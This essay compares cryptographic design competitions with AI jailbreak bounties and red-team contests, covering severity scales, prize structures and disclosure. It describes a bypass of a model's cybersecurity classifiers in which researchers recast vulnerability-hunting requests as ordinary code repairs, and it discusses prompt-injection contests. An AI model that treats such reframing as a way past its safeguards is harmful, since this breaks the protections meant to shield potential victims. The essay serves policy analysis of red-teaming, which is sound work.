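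For SHA-3, NIST set this level far too high by requiring 2^512 operations. If every atom in the observable universe, about 10^80 in all, were a computer that had performed 10^18 operations a second since the Big Bang, these computers would together have done less than one part in 10^38 of the work.

The requirement protected nobody from a realistic attacker, but it could have eliminated good designs. A design would have failed it because of an attack requiring 2^480 operations, although nobody could ever run that attack. Bernstein argues that the resulting loss of speed became a security problem itself, because slow functions attract complaints and delay adoption, and some programmers may then use something weaker or nothing at all. A badly chosen threshold can therefore make a safe design look broken or discourage people from using it.

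### Questions, scenarios and permitted users

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that making any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible and that it expects people to find some in its own models. Most developers have no security claim to test, so they define success in a bounty by a list of questions or a scenario.

OpenAI's bounty on GPT-5.5 used five biology questions, and a single jailbreak had to work on all of them. For the standing programme that followed, OpenAI describes the target only as a "predefined biosafety challenge". It says it may give smaller awards for partial wins, at its discretion.

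A pass-or-fail test of this kind is simple to explain and leaves little to argue about, but it is stricter than it looks. If a technique works on 80% of dangerous biology questions, and its success on each is independent of the others, it will succeed on all five only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The test also treats the questions as equally important. Someone who extracts only the most dangerous answer fails, even though that answer might be the one a weapon-maker needs.

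Anthropic sorts jailbreaks of its cybersecurity safeguards by what they get the model to do. Its cautious classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets only these requests through. A narrow harmful jailbreak makes the model do one specific dangerous thing, which is less serious than a universal jailbreak. Under this scheme, a user can get round a safeguard without causing any danger, much as a cryptanalyst can break AES without reading anyone's messages.

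Applying the scheme requires knowing which category a request falls into, and Anthropic has published a list of four for its Claude Fable 5 model. Writing ransomware is a prohibited use. Developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) is "high-risk dual use" because security professionals do it legitimately, but the company blocks it too. Scanning publicly accessible systems is low-risk, and the classifiers block some of it as part of the safety margin. Fixing known flaws is benign. Getting the model to reveal its system prompt doesn't count as a break, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts. In the SaTML contest, by contrast, the task was to extract a secret from the system prompt.

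Since October 2026, whether an output counts as a serious jailbreak or ordinary paid work has also depended on the account that requested it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals whose identity and purpose Anthropic has checked. Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 5.5 model on ten simulated hacking operations, with five attempts at each. For an ordinary user, the classifiers stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. For someone with the basic level of access, which covers defensive work, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. For an authorised team that simulates attacks, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Organisers therefore need to specify the attacker's level of access as well as the forbidden task.

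### The Fable 5 affair

In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak led the US government to force two AI models off the market. The people involved had no shared standard for deciding how serious the jailbreak was.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for defending important software. Fable 5 went to the public with strict cybersecurity classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

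Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a Glasswing partner, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty, read their report at Anthropic's request. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave the model open-source programs with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems. When the researchers presented the same work as ordinary repairs, it complied, and they took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

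Amazon told Anthropic about the finding, and soon afterwards told the government. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials to share its report. At least five other companies also contacted the administration.

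Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

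Lutnick used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to apply them to AI models and to online access to those models. People had long read three Commerce Department opinions, published between 2009 and 2014, as putting remote use of cloud software outside the controls. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

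On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a statement in which Lutnick said his department had worked closely with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5.

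During the suspension, Anthropic tried Amazon's test cases on other models. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only the safety margin.

It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The company says government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests. Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier acts on the request and leaves the model's abilities unchanged, so Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities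 in Amazon's report.

### Was the jailbreak serious?

Moussouris thought that the researchers had found no real bypass. Defenders need a model to repair code, explain the repair and test it, and she argued that no fix could stop this without making the model worse at defence. The new classifier partly supports her argument, because it blocked the technique but also refused some requests from ordinary programmers. However, Fable 5 had refused the direct request, so the researchers did get past a safeguard. Whether that counts as a jailbreak depends on whether Anthropic meant to block the work itself or blocked it only as part of a safety margin, and the company published its detailed list of categories only afterwards.

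Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. After talking to technical staff on the case, he says in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* that Amazon's findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. The letter is good evidence that defenders value these abilities, but weaker evidence about the finding itself, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

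*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, a company that runs its own bounty for AI flaws, worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The same collection included 91 that worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 that worked on Opus 4.7. If one working jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, both older models would have had to be withdrawn first. But the count doesn't measure how dangerous any of the 11 was.

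The government has explained its position only in pieces. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that officials had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the export controls "a last resort". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official also blames the company's response to the warning. Anthropic's side disputes parts of this account, including how hard its executives were to reach.

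Officials had concerns beyond the Amazon report. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to fears that a Chinese group had used Mythos. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he referred questions about the analysis to CAISI and said other departments had not formally reviewed the order because the law did not require them to.

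None of these statements gives a technical reason for thinking the jailbreak dangerous. The closest is an official's remark to Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official compared whole models, whereas Anthropic compared the jailbreak's output with what weaker models produce. People who expect the safeguards to fail eventually will care most about the model's underlying ability, while those who expect them to hold in the places that matter will care about what has actually leaked.

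Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but it can't show that the technique would have been equally harmless on harder code. The researchers used known and planted vulnerabilities, which weaker models could also find. An attacker would use the same technique on code with flaws that only Fable 5 could detect, and nobody has published such a test. Still, the government acted before anyone had produced evidence of that danger. Amazon's finding deserved a quick investigation, but the public record does not justify a worldwide shutdown in response.

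### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

By 18 June the two sides were discussing a joint way to judge future jailbreaks, according to a Politico report that Herrera and Nolan cite. After the models returned, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers only cybersecurity and runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

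An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | Works on one vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
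| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, and ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using AI models. A jailbreak might give an expert hacker valuable help but take very patient prompting to use. Reliability also affects the capability gain score. If the model lists a hundred vulnerabilities and only three are real, an attacker who can't tell which three has gained much less.

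The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding belongs roughly at this level, because much weaker public models produced the same results. An assessor who believed the technique could also uncover flaws that those models can't find would score capability gain higher and go on to the other axes.

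Assessors may raise the provisional level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it for a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix, or one that becomes more dangerous in combination with another. A single output can also be enough to justify raising it. If an unreliable jailbreak reveals a critical vulnerability in widely used software, that vulnerability is an emergency even if the jailbreak never works again.

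The one-way rule stops a developer from scoring a jailbreak as critical and then lowering the rating to medium. But an assessor who wants a low rating can still choose low scores on the individual axes. Discoverability is especially open to judgement, since nobody can be sure that criminals haven't found a technique independently.

### When the baseline moves

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used Java software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when the flaw became public, would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would have a capability gain of zero and a grade of CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the grade falls because the attacker's other tools have improved.

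In cryptography, the baseline for a break is fixed. Exhaustive search of a 128-bit key takes up to 2^128 trials whatever computers cost, so the biclique attack will always take about 3.7 times less computation. Attacks from 1999 and 2026 can therefore be compared directly. The money and time an attack requires do change, and they determine when users have to replace a cipher. DES always had 2^56 keys, but searching them became practical as hardware improved. Cryptographers can therefore report whether someone has broken a design separately from whether anyone has the money and time to carry out the attack. The CJS scale combines these two judgments. It also counts secrecy in the grade, so publishing a jailbreak makes it more severe, whereas the biclique attack's complexity was still 2^126.1 after publication.

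A moving baseline makes sense because blocking something that every scanner does deprives defenders of a useful tool and barely hinders attackers. A fixed list of forbidden tasks would soon be full of things that anyone could do with a free model. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to Fable 5. It tries to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and regards the rest as low-risk.

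However, a moving baseline can lower the grade even when the danger remains. Suppose three companies release models that can be jailbroken into finding the same critical flaws. Once jailbreaks for two of the models are public, a jailbreak of the third adds little to what attackers already have, so its developer can reasonably score it near zero. Each developer can make the same argument by pointing to the other two models, although the public would be safer if all three companies fixed theirs. The scale measures only what one more jailbreak adds, so a government concerned about the total danger needs another measure.

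Grades also go out of date. "CJS-2" means little without the date and a list of the tools the assessor compared, and grades from different years are not comparable. Someone also has to run the comparison on rival models. In the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic did this itself, with an obvious interest in the result, though it named the models so that anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the work. An organiser who adopts such a scale should require the date and list of tools with every grade, and should keep the original output so that someone else can rescore it later.

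Security professionals already grade ordinary software flaws with a similar method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal as explicitly modelled on CVSS.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cybersecurity safeguards. Kumari notes in *Explained* that the forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the method now has support from competing companies. According to Ferreira, the framework has four axes similar to Anthropic's, graded from 0 to 3, and keeps the moving baseline. The main difference is that capability gain sets a ceiling on the overall grade as well as a floor. A public, easy jailbreak that works everywhere can't get a top grade if it gives attackers only a little help.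 The choice of comparison tools therefore matters even more, because an assessor who sets the baseline too high can no longer make up for it on the other axes. The forum is taking comments until 21 December.

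## Rewarding the attackers

### Why cryptanalysts worked without a prize

NIST paid nothing for a successful attack on an AES or SHA-3 candidate. Cryptanalysts attacked them anyway, mainly because a break made a good paper, and Bernstein writes that academic cryptographers earn their living primarily by producing papers. An attack on a candidate was fairly easy to publish because the target was famous and its designers had named a figure to beat. The chance of success was also good, since cryptanalysts publicly broke five of the fifteen AES submissions within a year.

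Designers had another motive, because every broken rival improved their own chances. For example, most of the Twofish team helped write an attack on seven of Rijndael's ten rounds. NIST could use the attack even though it came from competitors, because anyone could check whether it was correct.

Rivalry did more harm where claims were harder to check. Eli Biham, one of Serpent's designers, reported that Rijndael took 1,276 processor cycles to encrypt a block on a Pentium, while the Twofish team reported 320. Bernstein thinks the most likely explanation is that one program was better written. But he warns that if an organiser gives slow programs the same weight as fast ones, competitors have a reason to write slow versions of each other's designs "accidentally". He sees a similar problem with marking a design down whenever someone says its structure looks dangerous, since rivals could say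 that about any design.

Some design teams offered prizes for attacks on their own entries. Schneier's company, Counterpane, put up $10,000 for the best attack on Twofish during the first round of AES. The Keccak team ran a contest with small cash prizes for breaking versions of its hash function with few rounds. Contestants had to produce an actual collision or a matching input, not just estimate the work required. Neither prize was much pay for months of expert work, but each drew attention to one design among many.

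### Bernstein's criticisms of the incentives

Attention was scarce because few people can do this work. Bernstein argues that a competition may not increase the scrutiny each design gets. It attracts cryptanalysts, but it also attracts designs that nobody would otherwise have written, and the experts must divide their time among all of them. Eliminating candidates in rounds helps because the remaining designs get more attention each time.

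Even the AES finalists may have had too little analysis. NESSIE, a joint project of European cryptographers, told NIST that the effort spent on evaluating the five had been "very limited", certainly compared with the 17 person-years IBM had spent on DES in the 1970s. Matching that figure for every finalist would have taken 85 person-years, or about 113 people working full time for the nine months of the final round. NESSIE didn't count the hours people spent on AES, and DES had only a 56-bit key despite IBM's effort. But the complaint gives some reason to doubt that publishing a design is enough to get it examined.

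An organiser can tell cryptanalysts which designs to study, but the others may then be neglected. eSTREAM, a European competition for stream ciphers, took 27 designs into its second phase and asked cryptanalysts to concentrate on ten. Two of the other 17 were among the eight winners. A very efficient attack then broke one of those two, F-FCSR, using only 13 megabytes of its output, and the organisers removed the cipher five months after announcing the winners.

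Bernstein's other criticism is that academics benefit when designs keep failing. An attacker who breaks a cipher gets a paper, its designers get another citation, and everyone gets a reason to propose a replacement. A cipher that works gives them much less to write about. He imagines a competition in which every cipher must have twice as many rounds as it seems to need. This would prevent most breaks, so cryptographers would have an incentive to call the extra rounds overkill and complain about the speed. Serpent had more than twice the rounds it needed and lost to Rijndael on performance.

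Bernstein's argument is about motives, and he doesn't measure how much they affected anyone's decisions. AES is a partial counterexample. Nobody has come close to a practical attack on the full cipher, yet cryptanalysts have published papers about it for more than two decades, because an attack that reaches one more round or is slightly more efficient is still publishable. A strong design can therefore support many careers. His point applies better to designers, who rarely suffer if their cipher fails and may lose a competition if they design it too cautiously.

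### What AI attackers can earn

AI developers pay cash, and the amounts have risen quickly.

| Date | Programme | Payment offered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | Up to $15,000 each |
| September 2024 | Gray Swan's first contest | $40,000 in total |
| December 2024 | Microsoft, LLMail-Inject | $10,000 in total |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, public demonstration | $10,000 and $20,000 to first finders |
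| March 2025 | Gray Swan, attacks on agents | $171,800 in total |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | Up to $25,000 each |
| September 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | $25,000 and $10,000 to first finders |
| By March 2026 | Gray Swan, indirect prompt injection | $40,000 in total |
| March 2026 | Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | Up to $35,000 each |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, standing programme | $50,000 |
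| October 2026 | Gray Swan, indirect prompt injection | $300,000 in total |

Anthropic's maximum more than doubled in under two years, but the range of jailbreaks it pays for narrowed. In 2024 Anthropic wanted universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas, including cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By May 2025, when Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000, cybersecurity was no longer on the list. Anthropic's March 2026 terms offer up to $35,000 and cover only biological threats.

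OpenAI shortened its task and then doubled the reward. In 2025 it offered $25,000 to the first person to get GPT-5 to answer ten questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. The GPT-5.5 bounty offered $25,000 for five questions. In July 2026 OpenAI raised the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

The public contests have grown as well. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a three-week contest with 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes, an average of about $86 each. Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Black contest, in October 2026, offered more than seven times as much prize money. Kahn names the sponsors as Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, whose own model, Beam, was among the targets. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the contest the largest and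 most realistic of its kind so far, and says contestants attacked agents in the same software that customers use.

These sums look less generous when divided by the hours people put in. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes for its February 2025 demonstration. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it in total, so the prizes come to roughly $15 an hour, and most of those participants won nothing.

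### First finders, novel findings and leaderboards

A prize for only the first finder is cheap to run and gets people started quickly. The organiser knows the maximum cost in advance and can stop checking reports once someone has won. But anyone who suspects others are ahead has a good reason to stay out, and someone who finds a different weakness a day later has no reason to report it.

Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2025. Two days into the demonstration, it offered $10,000 to the first person to get answers to all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to get them with a universal jailbreak. Nobody got through all eight until the sixth day, and then four entrants succeeded within two days. Two of them qualified for the prizes. The rules entitled the other two to nothing, although one had used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal, but the company paid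 them a further $25,000 between them. This was fair, and it probably made people more willing to enter the next contest, but an organiser who expects several good entries should promise the money at the start.

Paying for every novel finding keeps people looking after the first success. Anthropic's standing bounty does this, on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Deciding what counts as novel is difficult. If someone disguises a question in one code and then another, they might have two jailbreaks or one. The attacker and the developer have opposing financial interests in that decision, because the developer pays more if the findings count as two.

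Software companies have a workable way to handle duplicate reports. Anthropic's public bounty for flaws in its computer systems pays only for the first of several duplicates, and pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Engineers can usually identify that cause because they have to repair it. A jailbreak may have no single cause. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) gives the difficulty of recognising duplicates as one reason the company does not pay for jailbreaks at all, and adds that any model may have an infinite number of them. Cryptographers can recognise duplicates more easily because a new attack has to improve on published figures.

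Leaderboards reward quantity. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on Gray Swan's contest of March and April 2025, whose $171,800 prize fund combined several rules. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* sets out how some of them worked:

- The 100 people with the most breaks overall shared $45,000, and speed settled ties.
- Another $45,000 came in three pools of $15,000, each divided equally among all the breaks in one part of the contest.
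- First breaks earned a bonus of $300 each, from a fund of $25,800.

A contestant could score only once for each forbidden behaviour on each model. In Gray Swan's example, a pool split among 3,000 breaks would pay $5 for each. Someone with no other winnings would then need 20 breaks to reach the $100 minimum for a payout (smaller sums carried over to later contests). The sensible strategy is to find one trick that works and try it on every model and behaviour. This gives the organisers plenty of data for comparing models, but it gives contestants little reason to spend a week on the hardest target. A $300 bonus partly corrects this, since it is worth 60 ordinary breaks at $5 each.

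Microsoft designed the scoring to make hard targets attractive. *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) listed prizes of $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 for the top four teams. Each combination of scenario, model and defence was a separate level. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), teams earned bonus points for being among the first to solve a level and for solving levels that few others could. The contestants' failures showed which defences were strongest, so nobody had to judge this in advance.

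A contest can also reward improvements to an attack that already works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with more than 500 participants, leaderboard prizes from $8,000 down to $250, and $200 for the shortest successful prompt. A rival could "steal" the $200 by finding a shorter one. Of all these rules, this one is closest to cryptanalysis, where a successful attack becomes the one for the next team to beat.

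An organiser who wants to know whether a product has any serious weakness should pay for each novel finding and accept some arguments about duplicates. A leaderboard is better for comparing products. A first-finder prize suits a short demonstration if the organiser also sets aside money for the runners-up.

### What developers don't pay for

Most jailbreaks earn no reward. When OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, it put jailbreaks out of scope and said it would run private campaigns for certain types of harm. The public programme covers prompt injections that hijack someone else's agent, if they work at least half the time. SecurityWeek reports that the programme's maximum reward is $7,500.

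The rules of Anthropic's public bounty, dated May 2026, also exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements by the model. Anthropic asks people to email these problems to a separate address. In July it invited security researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, but announced no payment for them. Its private bounty does pay, but its scope is biological, so getting a model to help with ransomware would not qualify.

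Google's position has changed little since 2024. That year, the company cited the trouble with duplicates and also argued that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. It planned instead to offer grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks. A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, reports that Google still did not reward people for getting a model to produce forbidden content. Google paid up to $20,000 for other AI flaws, such as an attack that makes an agent take harmful actions.

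Google's argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session makes sense for rude language, but not for weapons. If a jailbreak helps someone make a pathogen, the victims are people who took no part in the conversation. This is presumably why OpenAI and Anthropic make an exception for biology.

The exclusions also save developers a lot of work. People post jailbreaks online for fun, and a company that paid even $250 for each would receive a huge number of minor reports. But a narrow scope can discourage people who have found something important. The forum essay objects to OpenAI's 50% threshold because an attacker may need to succeed only once. Its author counted six rewarded reports in OpenAI's public programme, with a recent average payment of $250, the minimum. The author thinks this is most likely because OpenAI's systems are mostly robust, but can't rule out a lack of publicity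 or a reluctance to pay, since the company doesn't publish which reports it accepts and rejects.

OpenAI pays much more for conventional security flaws than for jailbreaks. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a new base maximum of $100,000 for exceptional critical findings, twice the reward for a universal biological jailbreak. With bonuses, the $172,000 maximum is more than three times that reward. Part of the difference may be that engineers can normally repair a security flaw for good, whereas a developer who pays for one jailbreak still has to worry about the next. Still, a skilled person choosing between the two kinds of work will notice the difference in pay.

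### Who takes part

Many people will try to jailbreak a chatbot, but very few succeed against strong safeguards. In Anthropic's February 2025 demonstration, 13,960 users tried, 339 got past at least one of the eight questions, and four entrants, one of them a team of two, got past all eight. An earlier private test had 183 active participants, who spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, an average of at least 16 hours each. None of them found a universal jailbreak, for which Anthropic had offered up to $15,000.

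Gray Swan's first contest, in September and October 2024, was much easier. It had 631 participants, 25 models and 100,000 attempts (Gray Swan, 2024). Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that the weakest models fell within minutes and that clever attackers could usually get past even the strongest within about a day. Developers have since made their models more robust, and the targets are now mostly agents, which take more technical skill to attack.

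Fredrikson thinks the pool of able attackers has shrunk, but Gray Swan's community has not. It has about 15,000 people, measured by membership of its online chat channel. He says it would have shrunk if the company had not worked hard to keep people interested. He also thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

His account is plausible, but Gray Swan sells the services of skilled attackers and so has an interest in describing them as scarce. Membership of a chat channel is also weak evidence of how many people can break a well-defended agent. The indirect prompt injection contest had fewer participants than the first contest (464 versus 631), but the tasks were too different for this to establish a trend.

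If Fredrikson is right, AI contests are starting to have the problem Bernstein described in cryptography. Gray Swan ran its indirect prompt injection arena in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then again in April, June, July and August, before the large contest in October. The same experts can also apply to the private bounties. Each new programme may attract some new people, but it also competes with the others for experts' time. A contest with few successful attacks may therefore simply have had few able attackers.

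Developers could rely more on automated attacks. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences with programs that adapted to each one, and the programs defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. But human contestants succeeded in every scenario they attempted, and the researchers considered people the most effective source of attacks tailored to a particular defence. They also noted that people are expensive and vary a lot in ability. A few very good entrants may be worth more to a contest organiser than thousands of casual ones.

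### A worked example: bounty, paper or public post

Suppose a researcher skilled at jailbreaking has 200 hours to spare. They could enter a confidential bounty with a $50,000 reward, study a model with public weights and write a paper, or spend just 20 hours finding a simpler jailbreak and post it online. The figures below are invented for illustration, and their dollar values for reputation are necessarily crude.

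| Choice | Assumptions | Expected value | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential bounty | 4% chance of $50,000, 10% chance of a $5,000 partial award | $2,500 | $12.50 |
| Paper | 40% chance of acceptance, worth $10,000 in later earnings | $4,000 | $20.00 |
| Public post | 30% chance of getting noticed, worth $1,500; 20% chance of losing an account worth $500 | $350 | $17.50 |

The 4% is generous, because only about 1% of the 339 people who made some progress in Anthropic's demonstration beat all eight questions, and only one entrant had a clearly universal jailbreak. Even with that figure, the paper is the better reward. The researcher can't count on getting both, because the bounty's non-disclosure agreement would normally prevent them from publishing the attack.

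With these figures, the bounty is worth more than the paper only if the chance of winning the full reward is above 7%. At OpenAI's earlier reward of $25,000, the chance would have to be above 14%, so doubling the prize makes the bounty worthwhile for more people. Paying only the first finder lowers the bounty's value. If 20 equally skilled rivals enter under that rule, the researcher's chance of winning the $50,000 falls from 4% to about 2.7%, and the bounty's expected value falls to about $1,900.

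The most important assumption is the value of the paper. To someone with no interest in a research career, it might be worth $2,000, which reduces its expected value to $800 and makes the bounty the better choice. A doctoral student might value it at far more than $10,000. A bounty is therefore likely to attract independent hackers and people with secure jobs, but lose many of the academics who would have attacked AES.

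Posting publicly brings a surprisingly high reward per hour because it takes so little time, although a tenth post would attract less notice than the first. The calculation also leaves out the harm to other people, since a working jailbreak for weapons questions could help someone dangerous.

### Can money replace academic credit?

Money motivates some people. The Melbourne lawyer who led Gray Swan's original arena had no obvious use for a paper at a cryptography conference, and a security professional may prefer $35,000 to a publication. Cash prizes can also reward useful work that journals would turn down, such as finding another variation on a known trick.

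But a confidential payment does little for a research career. Under Anthropic's terms, participants may say that they took part, but they need permission to describe what they found, even after the company has fixed it. A future employer can't judge the work, and other researchers can't cite it or build on it. The income is also unreliable. In the example above, the bounty hunter has an 86% chance of earning nothing from 200 hours of work, and can't turn the failed attempts into a paper on why the defence held.

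Money doesn't remove the conflict of interest that Bernstein complained about either. Someone who lives on bounties earns the most when a developer blocks each jailbreak narrowly and leaves a similar one to find next month. The developer has a reason to fix the flaw properly, because it also pays for the next jailbreak. But $50,000 is a small expense for a company of OpenAI's size.

Several organisers offer both money and recognition. Microsoft invited the winners of LLMail-Inject to present the results with its own researchers at an academic conference. The paper by Abdelnabi and colleagues lists authors from security companies such as Trend Micro, SK Shieldus and HiddenLayer, some with a trophy beside their names. In its *Proving Ground*, Gray Swan sets weekly challenges that build a public record of a contestant's successes, which the company presents as a route to well-paid security work.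 Gray Swan has also added training certificates to its redesigned arena and invites the best performers to join paid tests.

A public record of this kind can help someone get a job in security, but it can't replace a paper for someone who wants a job in research, because it shows only how often the person succeeded. When an attack is too dangerous to publish, the developer can still name the person who found it, as Anthropic did with the winners of its 2025 demonstration. The developer could also confirm which system the person defeated and how serious the finding was, which would take little effort and give the researcher evidence of the work.

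## Deciding who may learn of a break

Anyone who breaks a NIST candidate may publish the attack, and usually does, because an unpublished attack does little to advance a cryptographer's career. In a private AI bounty, participants may normally tell only the developer how they broke the model.

### How an attack on a cipher becomes public

Skein, a SHA-3 finalist, is a typical case. In 2010 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ivica Nikolić and Christian Rechberger attacked a version of Skein's internal cipher that kept more than two thirds of its rounds. They used pairs of inputs in which one was a copy of the other with the bits of every word shifted in a circle. A good cipher quickly destroys this resemblance, partly by mixing in irregular constants. One of Skein's constants was an alternating string of 0s and 1s, which looks the same after a shift of two places, so it barely disturbed the resemblance.

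The finding then passed through several hands, all in public:

1. The attackers posted a preprint and presented the work at a conference, where other cryptographers could question it.
2. Anyone with an opinion could send it to NIST's public mailing list.
3. Skein's designers answered by replacing the constant when NIST next allowed changes, and explained why.
4. NIST discussed the published attacks on each finalist in its final report, with references, so readers could look up the evidence themselves.

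CAESAR, a later competition that Bernstein helped run, turned this custom into a rule. Cryptographic competitions' *CAESAR call for submissions, final* (2014) invited designs for authenticated ciphers, which encrypt data and detect tampering. The selection committee had to base its decisions on published analyses. Designers who disagreed with an analysis had to reply promptly and in public. Bernstein called private lobbying of committee members "contrary to the principles of public evaluation", and a team that tried it risked disqualification.

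Without such a rule, a designer could privately tell a committee member that a rival's cipher looked weak, and the rival would have no chance to respond. Committee members could enter their own designs, but Bernstein explained that they would not take part in discussions of those designs. The committee also promised to cite the published analyses behind its choice of each selected cipher. Bernstein (2016) did so in *end of CAESAR round 2*, which announced the 15 candidates for the third round. The promise did not cover rejected ciphers, so an eliminated team might not learn why its cipher was rejected.

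The rule also applied only to what the committee could use. Nobody can make a cryptanalyst publish, and an intelligence agency that finds a break has good reasons to keep it secret. Cryptographers have long known this because of DES.

### The attack that the designers of DES kept secret

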